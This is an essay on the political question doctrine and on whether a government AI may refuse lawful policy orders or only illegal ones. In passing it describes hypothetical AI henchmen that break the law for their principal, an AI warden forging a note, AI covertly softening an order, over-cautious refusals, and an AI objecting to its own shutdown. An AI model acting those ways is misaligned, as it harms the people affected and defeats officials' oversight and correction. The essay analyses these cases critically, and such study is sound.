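# The political question doctrine and the official decisions that AI should not second-guess

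## Background: government AI, elected officials and the proposed line

The political question doctrine is a rule under which federal courts in the United States decline to decide a dispute when the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress or the President, or when no legal standard exists for deciding it. The Supreme Court set out its tests for such disputes in Baker v. Carr (1962). On many other questions, judges do rule but give weight to the responsible official's view. Both practices rest partly on the idea that some decisions belong to people whom voters can remove.

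Government AI, meaning an AI system that does official work on the instructions of public officials, raises a similar problem. A few of the orders it receives may be illegal, and many more will be lawful but wrong in somebody's view. One tempting rule would let the AI refuse an illegal order but not a lawful one, however bad it looks. Judges have long separated questions of law from questions for politicians, so their doctrine is a natural place to look for the boundary. But they built it for courts, and extending it to software is an analogy, not settled law. The boundary already matters in practice. Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the AI company Anthropic allow use of its model "for all lawful purposes".

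### Who decides, who carries out, who reviews

Congress passes statutes and approves spending. The President, department heads and civil servants carry the statutes out. A statute rarely settles every detail. It may require a department to pay a benefit but let the department's secretary set the amount within a range. The secretary's decision is a policy choice, meaning a choice among options that the law leaves open, made by weighing values, interests or predictions. Legality is the separate question of whether the Constitution, statutes, treaties and binding court orders permit the act at all.

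Courts get involved late, and only if someone sues. The claim must also be justiciable, which means fit for a court to decide. If it is not, the judge dismisses it without ruling on whether the official acted lawfully, so a dismissal does not mean that the court approved the act.

A judge who defers, by contrast, reviews the decision but gives weight to the official's judgment. How much weight varies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge who thinks a benefit rule is foolish will still uphold it if the agency stayed within its statute and gave decent reasons.

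The executive branch also reviews itself. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advise on whether a plan is lawful, sometimes on questions that never reach a court. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". An AI is not an employee in any ordinary sense, but an agency could easily write the same rule into its instructions. The AI would then have to accept the President's reading of a statute, even when the legality of the President's own order is in question.

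### Law-following AI

The fullest proposal for AI that declines illegal orders is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). It concerns AI agents, defined as systems able to do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. From agency law it takes the term "principal", the person for whom an agent acts. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, but only within the law. It also declines to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order, which *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the definition. The idea follows an older rule for human agents, who must obey the law whatever the principal wants, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes in its analysis of the proposal.

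By contrast, what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman" is also loyal and usually obeys the law, but only to avoid legal penalties for its principal. It breaks the law whenever the benefit to its principal is larger than the penalty.

Lawbreaking by AI is especially worrying in government because a human official who breaks the law risks prison, lawsuits and disgrace, while an AI risks none of them. The article's best illustration is a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden makes an example of him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under the federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner cannot sue it, because the statute reaches only a "person". He also has no claim against the medical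 staff, who acted on a forged note, or against the state, which is immune. The case is a constructed one, since it depends on choosing a state with unusually strong immunity, but it shows how a remedy can vanish when a machine takes over an official's job.

The worry is greater with a head of state who wants to become a dictator. Such a leader needs soldiers, police and clerks to go along, and some of them may refuse, whereas AI henchmen would obey.

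O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to comply rigorously with the core of constitutional and criminal law and with basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), but not to obey every law. They care far less about jaywalking, and they accept that an agent should perhaps take some legal risks. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress could require proof that AI agents follow the law before agencies spend money on them.

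The article argues that law has a better claim to an AI's obedience than the developer's own values. As an example of relying on the developer's values, it cites Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and refused requests for a white couple. Many people concluded that the developer's politics had shaped the product. Law at least comes from elected legislatures, and courts can settle what it means. This argument also supports restraint about policy, though the article does not take it that far. If a developer's values should not override an ordinary user's lawful request, they have an even weaker claim against an elected official's lawful order.

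The proposal leaves open how an agent should handle contested law. An agent could rely on its own legal judgment, but it might then reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which would tie it to a human authority. The prediction would need limits, so that the agent does not factor in its chances of bribing the judge or persuading the President to grant a pardon. Prediction also fails where a rule binds the executive but is unlikely ever to reach a court "in justiciable form", a phrase that O'Keefe and colleagues take from a study of the Office of Legal Counsel. The political question doctrine raises this problem, because an agent that correctly predicts a judge would dismiss the case has learned nothing about whether the order is lawful.

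Other gaps follow from this one. The 2025 workshop discussed whether such an AI should read statutes by their text or by their purpose, but did not settle the question. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) favours systems that respect the spirit of the law as well as the letter, partly so that they do not exploit undiscovered loopholes. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the boundary harder to maintain, because an AI that considers a statute's purpose is already close to judging whether the official's plan serves that purpose well. It is also unclear whether Congress may require AI that would reject the President's own interpretation of a law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think it probably may, but want a more rigorous argument before anyone relies on that conclusion.

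### The counter-majoritarian objection

Suppose the technical side worked perfectly. Somebody could still ask what business an AI has blocking an elected official.

The legal scholar Alexander Bickel asked the same question about judges in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). He called judicial review "a counter-majoritarian force in our system" (quoted in The American Prospect, 2005) because the Supreme Court overrides the people's chosen representatives when it strikes down what a legislature or an elected executive has done. According to *Judicial Review and Democracy*, Bickel therefore demanded that judges reconcile their supremacy with democratic theory closely enough that the boundaries of that supremacy can be drawn with some precision.

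Bickel's objection applies even more strongly to an AI than to a judge. A President nominates a federal judge, the Senate confirms the nominee, higher courts correct the judge's errors and Congress can impeach. An AI model typically comes from a private company and is subject to none of these checks. Hundreds of offices may also use the same model at once, so one odd reading of a statute could take effect in all of them on the same day. The present administration already makes a version of Bickel's complaint about human officials. Its February 2025 order states that those who wield vast executive power must be "supervised and controlled by the people's elected President" (Federal Register, 2025). A President who takes that view of agency commissioners is unlikely to let a language model block presidential decisions.

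Among Bickel's critics, John Hart Ely argued that judges serve democracy when they keep the political process open and representative, according to *The New Countermajoritarian Difficulty*. That article itself finds the countermajoritarian difficulty in the Senate and the Electoral College as much as in the courts. A contributor to SCOTUSblog's *Online Alexander Bickel symposium* goes further, arguing that the Constitution is deliberately anti-majoritarian, so a court that enforces it against a majority is serving the Constitution's purpose.

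Only part of this helps an AI, because the Constitution establishes a role for judges but not for AI. But Bickel's objection has little force when an AI refuses an official's order to do something a statute forbids. Congress is elected too, so the AI is holding the official to a decision that voters' representatives already made. The objection is much stronger against an AI that relies on its own reading of a vague constitutional phrase, and strongest against one that relies on no law at all.

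### Three orders

Three invented orders make the problem concrete.

Order (a): a department secretary tells the AI to draft a rule that cuts a benefit to the lowest level the statute allows. Families will lose money they depend on, and the AI's own forecast may be that the savings are small and the hardship large. Still, Congress left the amount to the secretary. Any quarrel with the order is a quarrel about values and forecasts, so it looks like policy. (If the secretary also told the AI to skip a legally required period of public comment, that instruction would raise a legal question, and the cut itself would remain a policy choice.)

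In order (b), an official tells the AI to stop payments to people who qualify, although the statute provides that the department "shall" pay them. This looks like a question of legality, because the AI has to interpret a mandatory word and check whether another provision allows an exception, not decide whether the payments are wise. Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* likewise counts an order that violates an enacted appropriation among those that a federal employee may legally refuse.

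In order (c), the President has begun a war that Congress has not authorised, and a commander tells the AI to plan the strikes. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the President commander in chief, so whether this war needed a vote is an important question of law. But Presidents and Congresses have disagreed about such questions for generations, courts have often declined to answer them, and the answers can depend on military and diplomatic facts that the AI may not have. The order therefore does not fit cleanly under policy or under legality.

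### Comply, advise, flag, refuse

An AI can respond to any of these orders in four ways. It can comply. It can advise the official that the cut will do harm or that the war looks unlawful, and leave the decision to the official. It can flag the order by reporting a legal doubt to someone with authority to settle it, and either continue or pause the work in the meantime. Finally, it can refuse to carry out the order.

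An AI second-guesses an official when it substitutes its own judgment for the official's by refusing, altering or delaying an order. Advice, however blunt, is therefore never second-guessing. Drafting a milder cut than the secretary asked for is, and it is worse than open refusal because the secretary may not notice. An AI that reports a doubt while it keeps working has not overridden anyone, but if it holds the order, it has imposed a delay and needs a reason for it.

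The proposed line is that an AI may object to illegality but never to policy, where objecting means refusing an order or delaying it. Under this rule, the AI may warn the secretary about order (a) but must then write the draft. It may refuse order (b). What it should do with order (c) depends on who decides whether the war is illegal and how sure they must be.

Human civil servants already work under a similar rule. *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026) describes the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, which bars agencies from punishing employees who refuse an order that would break a law, rule or regulation. (This is Sean O'Keefe, not the Cullen O'Keefe of the law-following proposal.) The Act does not protect employees who refuse an order because they disagree with the policy. A body such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal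 employment disputes, ultimately decides whether the order would have broken the law, whatever the employee's own opinion.

Two features of the human arrangement do not carry over to AI. First, an employee who refuses an order and turns out to be wrong about the law can lose their job, which keeps refusals rare and serious, but an AI has no job to lose. The lack of fear that makes a henchman dangerous would also make an over-cautious AI quick to refuse, so something else has to restrain it. Second, a person who cannot accept an order can resign. Gotbaum and O'Keefe mention Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor who quit in January 2026 after she was told to stop investigating the immigration agent who killed Renée Good. An AI can leave a task only by refusing it, so "never" restricts an AI more than it restricts a person.

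What people call "illegal" can also depend on their politics. When Democratic members of Congress urged soldiers and intelligence officers in November 2025 to refuse illegal orders, Tuccille (2025), a libertarian columnist, doubted that those members would want tax and firearms agents told the same under a Democratic President. He has a point, and an AI can fairly be tested for the same inconsistency. Its answer on order (b) should be the same whichever party's official wants the payments stopped.

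The "never" is also stricter than anything in the law-following proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues say expressly that law need not be the only constraint on an AI agent, and they leave room for agents to reason about morality. Anyone who wants to forbid every refusal on policy grounds, including refusal to carry out a lawful cut that the AI expects to cause deaths, has to defend that ban separately.

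## The political question doctrine and its six tests

The political question doctrine is narrower than its name suggests. Courts refuse to answer particular questions, but they regularly decide cases with major political consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* points out that the Supreme Court once upheld a subpoena against a sitting President. In Baker v. Carr, the Court listed its tests for identifying political questions to explain why none of them applied.

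### From Marbury to the "political thicket"

Lawyers usually trace the idea to Marbury v. Madison (1803). Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that when the law gives an official a specific duty, anyone whose rights depend on it can go to court. When the Constitution leaves the official a free choice, such as whom to nominate to an office, the official's acts are "only politically examinable". Voters and Congress, not judges, can punish a bad nomination. On Marshall's account, orders (a) and (b) would both be easy cases, since the first is a free choice and the second breaks a specific duty.

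Luther v. Borden (1849) extended the idea. In the 1840s, Rhode Island still operated under a royal charter of 1663, and rebels set up a rival government. One of their supporters sued a militiaman who had broken into his house on the charter government's behalf, so the outcome depended on which government was lawful. The challenge to the charter rested on the Guarantee Clause, under which the United States guarantees every state "a Republican form of government". The Court held that Congress decides which government of a state is the established one and that judges must accept its decision. It also worried about the chaos that would follow if a court declared a state's whole government void.

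A century later the same clause came up in disputes over electoral maps. In Colegrove v. Green (1946), Illinois had not redrawn its congressional districts for more than a generation, although its population had moved. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side but less than a majority of the Court. "Courts ought not to enter this political thicket," he warned, in a passage that the Federal Judicial Center's *Baker v. Carr* (2020) reprints. He thought voters should elect fairer state legislatures or appeal to Congress. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the Court could protect the right to vote even though elections are political.

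### Baker v. Carr

Frankfurter's advice could not help voters whose legislature was the problem. Tennessee's constitution required the legislature to redraw its own districts every ten years, but it had last done so in 1901. By 1960 the number of eligible voters had grown from 487,380 to 2,092,891, and a vote in rural Moore County counted as much as nineteen in Hamilton County. The legislators who benefited from the old map would not change it. Voters could not bypass them, because the state had no referendum and only the legislature could call a constitutional convention.

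Charles Baker and other voters sued in 1959, claiming that the map denied them the equal protection of the laws, which the Fourteenth Amendment requires of every state. A three-judge trial court agreed that Tennessee had violated their rights but dismissed the case because it took Colegrove to mean that judges could not provide a remedy.

In March 1962 the Supreme Court reversed by 6 votes to 2 in Baker v. Carr. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion held that the federal courts had jurisdiction, that the voters were entitled to sue and that their claim was justiciable, but it sent the case back without ruling on whether the map was unconstitutional. Brennan reasoned that the doctrine exists to keep federal courts from intruding on Congress and the President, whereas this case concerned a state legislature. He added that the voters relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which judges already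 knew how to apply, and not on the Guarantee Clause, which had given judges no usable standards.

Frankfurter dissented, arguing that legislators should decide how much numerical equality matters when a state draws its districts. He also doubted that a court could order any sensible relief. Justice John Marshall Harlan objected on the merits, arguing that the Equal Protection Clause did not require equally weighted votes.

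Later events answered part of Frankfurter's objection. Tennessee enacted a new plan within three months, though the trial court still found the state senate districts irrational. In Reynolds v. Sims (1964), the Supreme Court required both houses of a state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population, a rule that is among the easiest in constitutional law to apply. But the Court had no such rule in 1962. A question that looks too vague for judges may become manageable once somebody proposes a workable rule, so a list of "political" questions drawn up in one decade can be out of date in the next.

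### The six tests

Brennan's opinion, which Oregon State University's *Political Question Doctrine* reprints in edited form, lists six signs of a political question. Any one of them justifies dismissal, but only if it is "inextricable" from the case. Brennan did not say how much weight each should have. In Vieth v. Jubelirer (2004), a plurality thought that he had probably listed them in descending order of importance and clarity.

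The first test is whether there is a "textually demonstrable constitutional commitment" of the question to another branch. There is one when the Constitution's own words give the decision to Congress or the President. The Supreme Court applied this test in Nixon v. United States (1993). Walter Nixon, a federal judge in Mississippi and no relation to the President, was imprisoned for lying to a grand jury but refused to resign and continued to collect his salary. After the House impeached him, a Senate committee heard the witnesses, and the full Senate convicted him on the committee's record. Nixon argued that the Constitution required the whole Senate to "try" him. The Court held that it could not decide the point, because the Senate has the "sole Power to try all Impeachments" and the word "try" is too imprecise to limit that power. Chief Justice William Rehnquist added that impeachment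 is the legislature's only check on judges, so judges should not have the final say over it. Justice David Souter agreed with the result but would have allowed review in an extreme case, such as a conviction decided by a coin toss.

Powell v. McCormack (1969) shows the limits of such a grant. The House refused to seat Adam Clayton Powell Jr., whom his New York district had re-elected, and relied on the clause that makes each house the judge of its own members' qualifications. The Court accepted that the House had this power but read it narrowly. The Constitution requires a representative to be at least 25, a citizen for seven years and an inhabitant of the state. The House may judge whether a member meets these three qualifications but may not add others, and a court can rule against it if it does.

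The second test is "a lack of judicially discoverable and manageable standards", meaning that judges have no legal rule for answering the question. In Goldwater v. Carter (1979), members of Congress sued after President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Four justices called this a political question because the Constitution sets out the Senate's part in making a treaty but not how a treaty ends. They also thought that Congress had enough power to oppose the President without a judge's help. They lacked a majority, however, and Justice Lewis Powell agreed to dismiss only because Congress had not yet confronted the President directly. Brennan himself dissented, arguing that the doctrine did not cover the prior question of which branch holds the power. The missing-standards argument failed in Baker because judges already had long experience of equal protection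 claims.

The third test is the closest to the everyday distinction between law and policy. It applies when a judge could not decide a case without first making a policy choice that is "clearly for nonjudicial discretion". Gilligan v. Morgan (1973) is an example. After National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State University in 1970, other students asked a federal court to set standards for the Guard's training, weapons and orders, and to supervise the results. The Supreme Court refused, noting that the Constitution gives Congress authority over the militia and that it was hard to think of an area in which courts have less competence. The justices added that judges could still hear claims about specific unlawful acts by soldiers, and a year later the Court let relatives of the dead students proceed with their suits for damages.

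The third test was not met in Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society (1986), a dispute over whether a statute required the Secretary of Commerce to certify that Japan's whaling was undermining an international convention. The answer could have upset relations with Japan, but the Court still decided the case because the meaning of a statute is a legal question even when the consequences are diplomatic.

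Brennan's fourth test applies if a court could not rule "without expressing lack of the respect due coordinate branches of government". A federal appeals court relied on it when it dismissed a Holocaust survivor's claims against German companies. The executive branch had negotiated with Germany to create a foundation to pay victims, and had recognised it as the only place to bring such claims. Taken literally, the test would abolish judicial review, since every ruling that a President or Congress broke the law implies that they were wrong. In Powell, the House argued that a ruling against it would show this lack of respect. The Court rejected the argument because judges sometimes have to read the Constitution differently from another branch.

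The fifth test is "an unusual need for unquestioning adherence to a political decision already made". It applies to decisions that would be especially harmful to reopen. Well before Baker, courts let the political branches determine when a war had begun or ended. In Nixon, the justices worried that a President removed by the Senate might sue to get the office back while a successor was already governing. But courts can still review urgent wartime decisions. In the Steel Seizure case of 1952, which predates Baker, the Court ruled against President Harry Truman's takeover of the steel mills during the Korean War.

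Finally, Brennan mentioned the risk of "embarrassment from multifarious pronouncements by various departments on one question". Branches of government might contradict one another, usually in dealings with foreign governments. A federal trial court cited this risk, among other reasons, when it declined to review the government's alleged decision to put Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen, on a list for targeted killing. The same concern did not stop the courts from hearing a passport dispute in Zivotofsky v. Clinton (2012).

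Respect, finality and embarrassment are reasons for a court not to decide a case even when it knows the legal answer, whereas a textual commitment is a reason to think that the answer belongs to someone else. Scholars accordingly disagree about the doctrine's foundation. On the "classical" view, a court must decide every case properly before it unless the Constitution itself gives the question to another branch. Bickel took the "prudential" view, under which a court may also decline to decide in order to protect its own standing. He worried that striking down a popular law would reduce the legitimacy of an unelected court, which "has no earth to draw strength from", and that upholding a bad law would lend it the court's prestige.

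Neither kind of dismissal means that the court approves of the act. An outsider can learn from a classical dismissal which branch the Constitution put in charge, but not when a court declines to rule because it fears a constitutional crisis.

### Zivotofsky and the statutory right

Congress passed a law in 2002 that allowed Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to record it, because the United States at the time took no position on who was sovereign over the city. The parents of Menachem Zivotofsky, who was born there in 2002, sued on his behalf. The lower courts dismissed the suit as a political question, reasoning that it would involve them in the dispute over Jerusalem's status.

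The Supreme Court disagreed by 8 votes to 1. The judges had to determine whether Zivotofsky had read the statute correctly and, if he had, whether the statute was constitutional. Courts ordinarily decide such questions, even when the subject is delicate, and neither question required the judges to decide whose city Jerusalem was. Zivotofsky eventually lost in 2015, when the Court held the statute unconstitutional because it intruded on the President's exclusive power to recognise foreign states. But the Court had decided his case on the law, and its ruling clarified the President's power.

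The Congressional Research Service expected the Zivotofsky decision to push courts towards deciding more statutory claims. Goldstein (2014), in *The Real Meaning of Zivotofsky*, read it as a signal that Congress can encourage review of sensitive national security policies by passing statutes about them. Courts have a good democratic reason to decide such claims, because a court that refuses to enforce a statute against the President sides with one elected branch over another. Brett Kavanaugh made this point as an appeals judge in El-Shifa, a case about a missile strike in Sudan. An unsigned Harvard Law Review note, *Political Question Doctrine*, goes further and concludes that the Court under Chief Justice John Roberts no longer accepts prudence as a reason to avoid a case. If that is correct, the last three of Brennan's tests have little force left in the Supreme Court.

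### Rucho and the missing standard

The most important modern use of the missing-standards test has been in cases about partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party. In 1986 the Court held that judges could hear such claims. In Vieth, in 2004, four justices wanted to overturn that decision because no court had found a workable way to judge gerrymandering claims. Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote to dismiss the case but left open the possibility that someone would find a standard later.

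In Rucho v. Common Cause (2019), the Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. Republicans in North Carolina had drawn a map intended to win them 10 of the state's 13 seats in the House of Representatives, and Democrats in Maryland had redrawn a district to take a seat from the Republicans. Chief Justice Roberts, who did not defend either map, argued that the Constitution allows legislators to take some account of party, so a judge would have to decide how much is too much, and the Constitution provides no standard for deciding that. The ruling covers only the federal Constitution, and *You've Got (political) Questions?* notes that the Court suggested state constitutions could contain standards that judges can apply.

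Justice Elena Kagan replied for the four dissenters that the Court had, for the first time, refused to remedy a constitutional violation because it thought the task beyond judges. She also denied that judges lacked a standard, since lower courts were already using one. They examined whether the mapmakers' main purpose was to entrench their party, whether the map substantially weakened their opponents' votes, and whether the state could offer a legitimate explanation for that effect. To measure the effect, an expert had a computer draw 3,000 maps of North Carolina that followed the state's own criteria apart from partisan advantage. Every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map did. The state's criteria supplied the baseline, so judges would not need a personal theory of fairness.

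Kagan's answer is convincing for maps this extreme. It is less complete on where the cut-off should lie, but judges set cut-offs in other areas. For example, under the equal-population rule that grew out of Baker, a state must justify a population gap of more than about ten per cent between its legislative districts. *Gerrymandering & Justiciability* also faults the majority's reasoning because Roberts demanded a manageable standard without supplying any constitutional standard for what counts as manageable.

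*Rucho* also shows how easily a refusal to decide can be treated as permission. It held that federal courts cannot hear challenges to partisan gerrymandering. *Anatomy of the Murder of the Voting Rights Act* (2026) argues that Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six justices in the Supreme Court's Voting Rights Act case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), treated *Rucho* as though it had made the practice constitutionally legitimate. The critic is openly hostile to *Callais*, but is right to distinguish declining to review a practice from approving it.

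### One doctrine, several or none

Some scholars doubt that the doctrine exists, and Grove (2015), in *The Lost History of the Political Question Doctrine*, counts Louis Henkin among them. Henkin argued in 1976 that many supposed political question cases simply uphold what the government did. His account fits the later Nixon decision well. The Court found nothing in the clause on impeachment trials that forbade a committee hearing, and a court would use much the same reasoning to hold the hearing lawful. *You've Got (political) Questions?* similarly criticizes the analysis in Rucho as indistinguishable from a decision on the merits. But Henkin's account fits Rucho badly in one respect, because Roberts expressly declined to condone the maps.

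Grove accepts that a doctrine exists but denies that it is old. In the nineteenth century, she argues, a "political question" was a question of fact that the political branches had already answered. In Williams v. Suffolk Insurance Co. (1839), for instance, the executive had determined which country controlled a foreign territory, and the Court accepted the answer "whether the executive be right or wrong". It then decided the case. Judges did not dismiss constitutional claims as unfit for a court, and until 1911 they even ruled on claims under the Guarantee Clause. The Court first called such a claim non-justiciable in 1912. From the 1930s to the 1950s, law professors taught a broad doctrine that the Court had never adopted. The Court then created a version of it in Baker.

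If Grove is right, nobody can defend the modern doctrine by appealing to its age. Brennan wrote that deciding whether the Constitution has given a matter to another branch is the job of the Court "as ultimate interpreter of the Constitution". The Court therefore decides which branch settles a constitutional question, and Grove finds that since 1962 it has mostly used this power to keep such questions for itself. The Congressional Research Service gives the conventional history, which begins with Marbury. The two accounts agree about what courts do today but differ on whether the doctrine was ever mainly a form of judicial restraint.

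Most of this debate concerns the Supreme Court, which hardly ever uses the doctrine. Bradley and Posner, in *The Real Political Question Doctrine*, count only three majority decisions in sixty years that dismissed a case on this ground: Gilligan, Nixon and Rucho. (Goldwater had only a plurality.) The lower courts have done so in hundreds of cases. From a sample of these, Bradley and Posner conclude that the lower courts' version is more concerned with foreign affairs, more prudential and often applied to claims that do not involve the Constitution. They attribute the difference to the fact that trial judges have less capacity than the Supreme Court to handle politically sensitive disputes and cannot choose which cases to hear. They also find that dismissal does not permanently rule out judicial review.

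Harrison (2017), in *The Political Questions Doctrines*, disputes the lower courts' version of the doctrine, arguing that many of them have mistaken it for a limit on their jurisdiction. They have refused on that basis to hear damages claims against officials and military contractors, and he says these refusals have no foundation in the Supreme Court's decisions. Someone who had studied only Zivotofsky would expect a judge to answer a statutory question about foreign policy, but trial courts often decline to.

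In April 2026, the Supreme Court decided Hencely v. Fluor, a case against a military contractor over a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The appeals court had rejected the contractor's political question defence in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the Supreme Court did not rule on that defence, so contractors can still raise it. Two months later, in Trump v. Cook, the Court held 5–4 that judges could review the President's removal "for cause" of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, and keep her in office in the meantime, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* explains. Although firing a central banker is highly political, the majority let judges examine whether the President had met the legal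 condition Congress set for it.

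## Which of a court's reasons for staying out apply to an AI

Several legal scholars have applied separation-of-powers reasoning to government AI. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the President's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* examines when friction from human officials is essential to liberty. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could give a President more control over the bureaucracy than was ever practical before. The main danger all three describe is an AI that obeys too easily. Using a court's reasons for restraint to limit an AI's refusals is a further inference.

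Brennan's six tests reduce to four reasons. A court stays out because the Constitution gave the decision to someone else, because no legal standard exists, because the answer requires a policy choice, or because the country needs respect between branches, finality or a single national voice.

### Authority that belongs to someone else

The Constitution assigns impeachment trials to the Senate, so a court that retried Walter Nixon would have been doing the Senate's job. An AI would have even less excuse for doing it, since the Constitution gives an AI no role. This reason for staying out therefore applies to an AI, but it applies too broadly. It excludes only a few of the many questions that judges may answer, but it would exclude every government decision for an AI, because all of them belong to somebody else. It therefore cannot separate order (a), the lawful benefit cut, from order (b),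 the instruction to stop payments that a statute requires.

Before an AI defers, it helps to ask who has the power to decide, because that may not be the person giving the order. In order (b), Congress decided that the department "shall" pay, so an AI that stops the payments because "this is the secretary's decision" gives the secretary a power that Congress kept. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* makes a broader version of this point, arguing that society's response to frontier AI is a "major question" for Congress and not the executive. That would not settle what an AI should do with a particular order, but "leave it to the elected officials" is incomplete advice when two sets of them claim the same decision.

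Constitutional theorists known as departmentalists deny that courts have the last word on what the law means. If they are right, an AI in the executive branch has a better reason to adopt the President's reading of a statute. But the AI still needs a reading of the statute, not just the President's wishes.

Rehnquist's point in Nixon, that judges should not control the check on judges, applies especially strongly to AI. An AI should be especially slow to refuse an order to audit, retrain, restrict or replace it, because an AI that found a legal objection to its own shutdown, for example, would be judging its own case.

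### No legal standard, or only a policy choice

Suppose a state legislature tells an AI to draw a map that wins its party as many seats as possible. The AI could easily produce thousands of comparison maps, as the expert did in Rucho, and measure how extreme the result is. Roberts's objection would remain, because more computing power cannot show how much partisan advantage is too much. The AI could consistently refuse every map above a cut-off it chose, but that cut-off would not be law. Before concluding that no standard exists, however, the AI has to look further than the Court did in Rucho, because a state constitution or statute may forbid the map.

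Judges also stay out of some questions because they know too little. That was part of the reasoning in Gilligan, the case about training the National Guard, but it applies less clearly to an AI on a military staff, which may have read every readiness report, as no judge has. Lawfare raises the related question of whether the traditional justification for deference still holds if AI gives judges and Congress expertise comparable to the executive's. Whatever the answer for judges, knowing more than a commander about training does not give anyone authority over it. Similarly, a model might forecast the effects of a benefit cut better than every economist in the department. Its forecast would be excellent advice, but the secretary would still decide how much hardship to accept for how much saving.

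The policy reason therefore applies to an AI almost unchanged, except that a judge can avoid a policy choice by dismissing the case, while an AI cannot avoid the many small policy choices in its work. Rozenshtein points to Heckler v. Chaney (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, because agencies have to ration scarce resources. An AI that ranks violations for investigators makes such rationing decisions thousands of times. Interpreting the law also involves policy choices. At the 2025 workshop on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues asked how such a system should handle legal rules that divide gains and losses, for instance between consumers and corporations. When an AI faces these choices, it can apply the priorities that officials have set, and ask the officials when they have set none.

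### Respect, finality and a single voice

Brennan's test about respect concerns "coordinate" branches, which are equals. A court that rules against the President publicly contradicts an equal branch, whereas an AI that declines a task is a subordinate refusing an instruction, and people outside the office may never hear of it. An official does have a claim on the AI's obedience, but that claim comes from the authority to give lawful instructions, so it does not cover unlawful ones.

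The need for finality depends on timing. An objection to an evacuation plan does little harm while the plan is a draft, but an AI that stops work halfway through the evacuation may leave people stranded. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues gives the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the allied troops relying on it. An AI should raise its doubts early, because it has less freedom to stop once other people depend on it for their safety.

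The concern that a country should speak with one voice applies to what an AI does in public. If a State Department AI had defied its instructions and printed "Israel" as Menachem Zivotofsky's place of birth in his passport, foreign governments could have taken the entry for American policy. The same AI could have told the department's lawyers in a memo that the statute seemed to require the entry without causing that confusion abroad.

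### The argument from the stronger case

There is a quicker route to restraint, which skips the four reasons and compares credentials. Lawyers call this kind of argument *a fortiori*. It runs as follows:

1. Federal judges, who have been through Senate confirmation, give written reasons and answer to higher courts, have a strong claim to decide what the law requires.
2. Judges must nevertheless leave political questions to elected officials.
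3. An AI has none of these credentials.
4. Anyone with weaker credentials must stay out of at least as much, and probably more.

If all four premises hold, an AI must stay out of every question that a court stays out of, and many that a court would decide.

The description of judges is fair, though slightly too favorable. The workshop report mentions scholarship finding that judicial opinions often deliberately omit parts of the reasoning behind them. Even so, the losing party gets a written opinion to challenge and can usually appeal to another court.

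An AI lacks these things only by default. It can write out its reasons, and an agency can keep them and appoint a person to hear appeals. Congress could also require government AI to refuse certain orders, which would give those refusals the authority of a statute. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, in a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, holds that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. An AI could plausibly meet the second condition if its reasons were public. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that AI agents may come to write, interpret and enforce law themselves, which would be a deeper problem for theories that trace the legitimacy of legal institutions to their human origins.

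The fourth premise is the one that fails, because credentials matter for power over other people. A judge needs them because a court order binds the President. The owner of a print shop has no Senate confirmation, publishes no reasons and hears no appeals, but even without these credentials she can generally turn down a contract to print leaflets for a war she thinks is unconstitutional.

The argument also becomes dangerous if being elected is the only credential that counts. In Seila Law v. CFPB (2020), the Supreme Court stressed that only the President and Vice President are elected by the whole nation. Rozenshtein does not think this is a good argument for presidential control, but argues that, if accepted, it would make the ideal civil service an AI that applied the President's preferences to millions of decisions. That AI would carry out order (b) without hesitation, even though Congress,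 which is also elected, had forbidden it.

### When a refusal becomes a veto

The print-shop reply is, in effect, that a refusal to help binds nobody, since officials can get the help elsewhere. Sometimes they can. Rozenshtein recounts that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Meta could not refuse because it had released the model openly, and an agency that runs an open model on its own servers does not need any company's cooperation.

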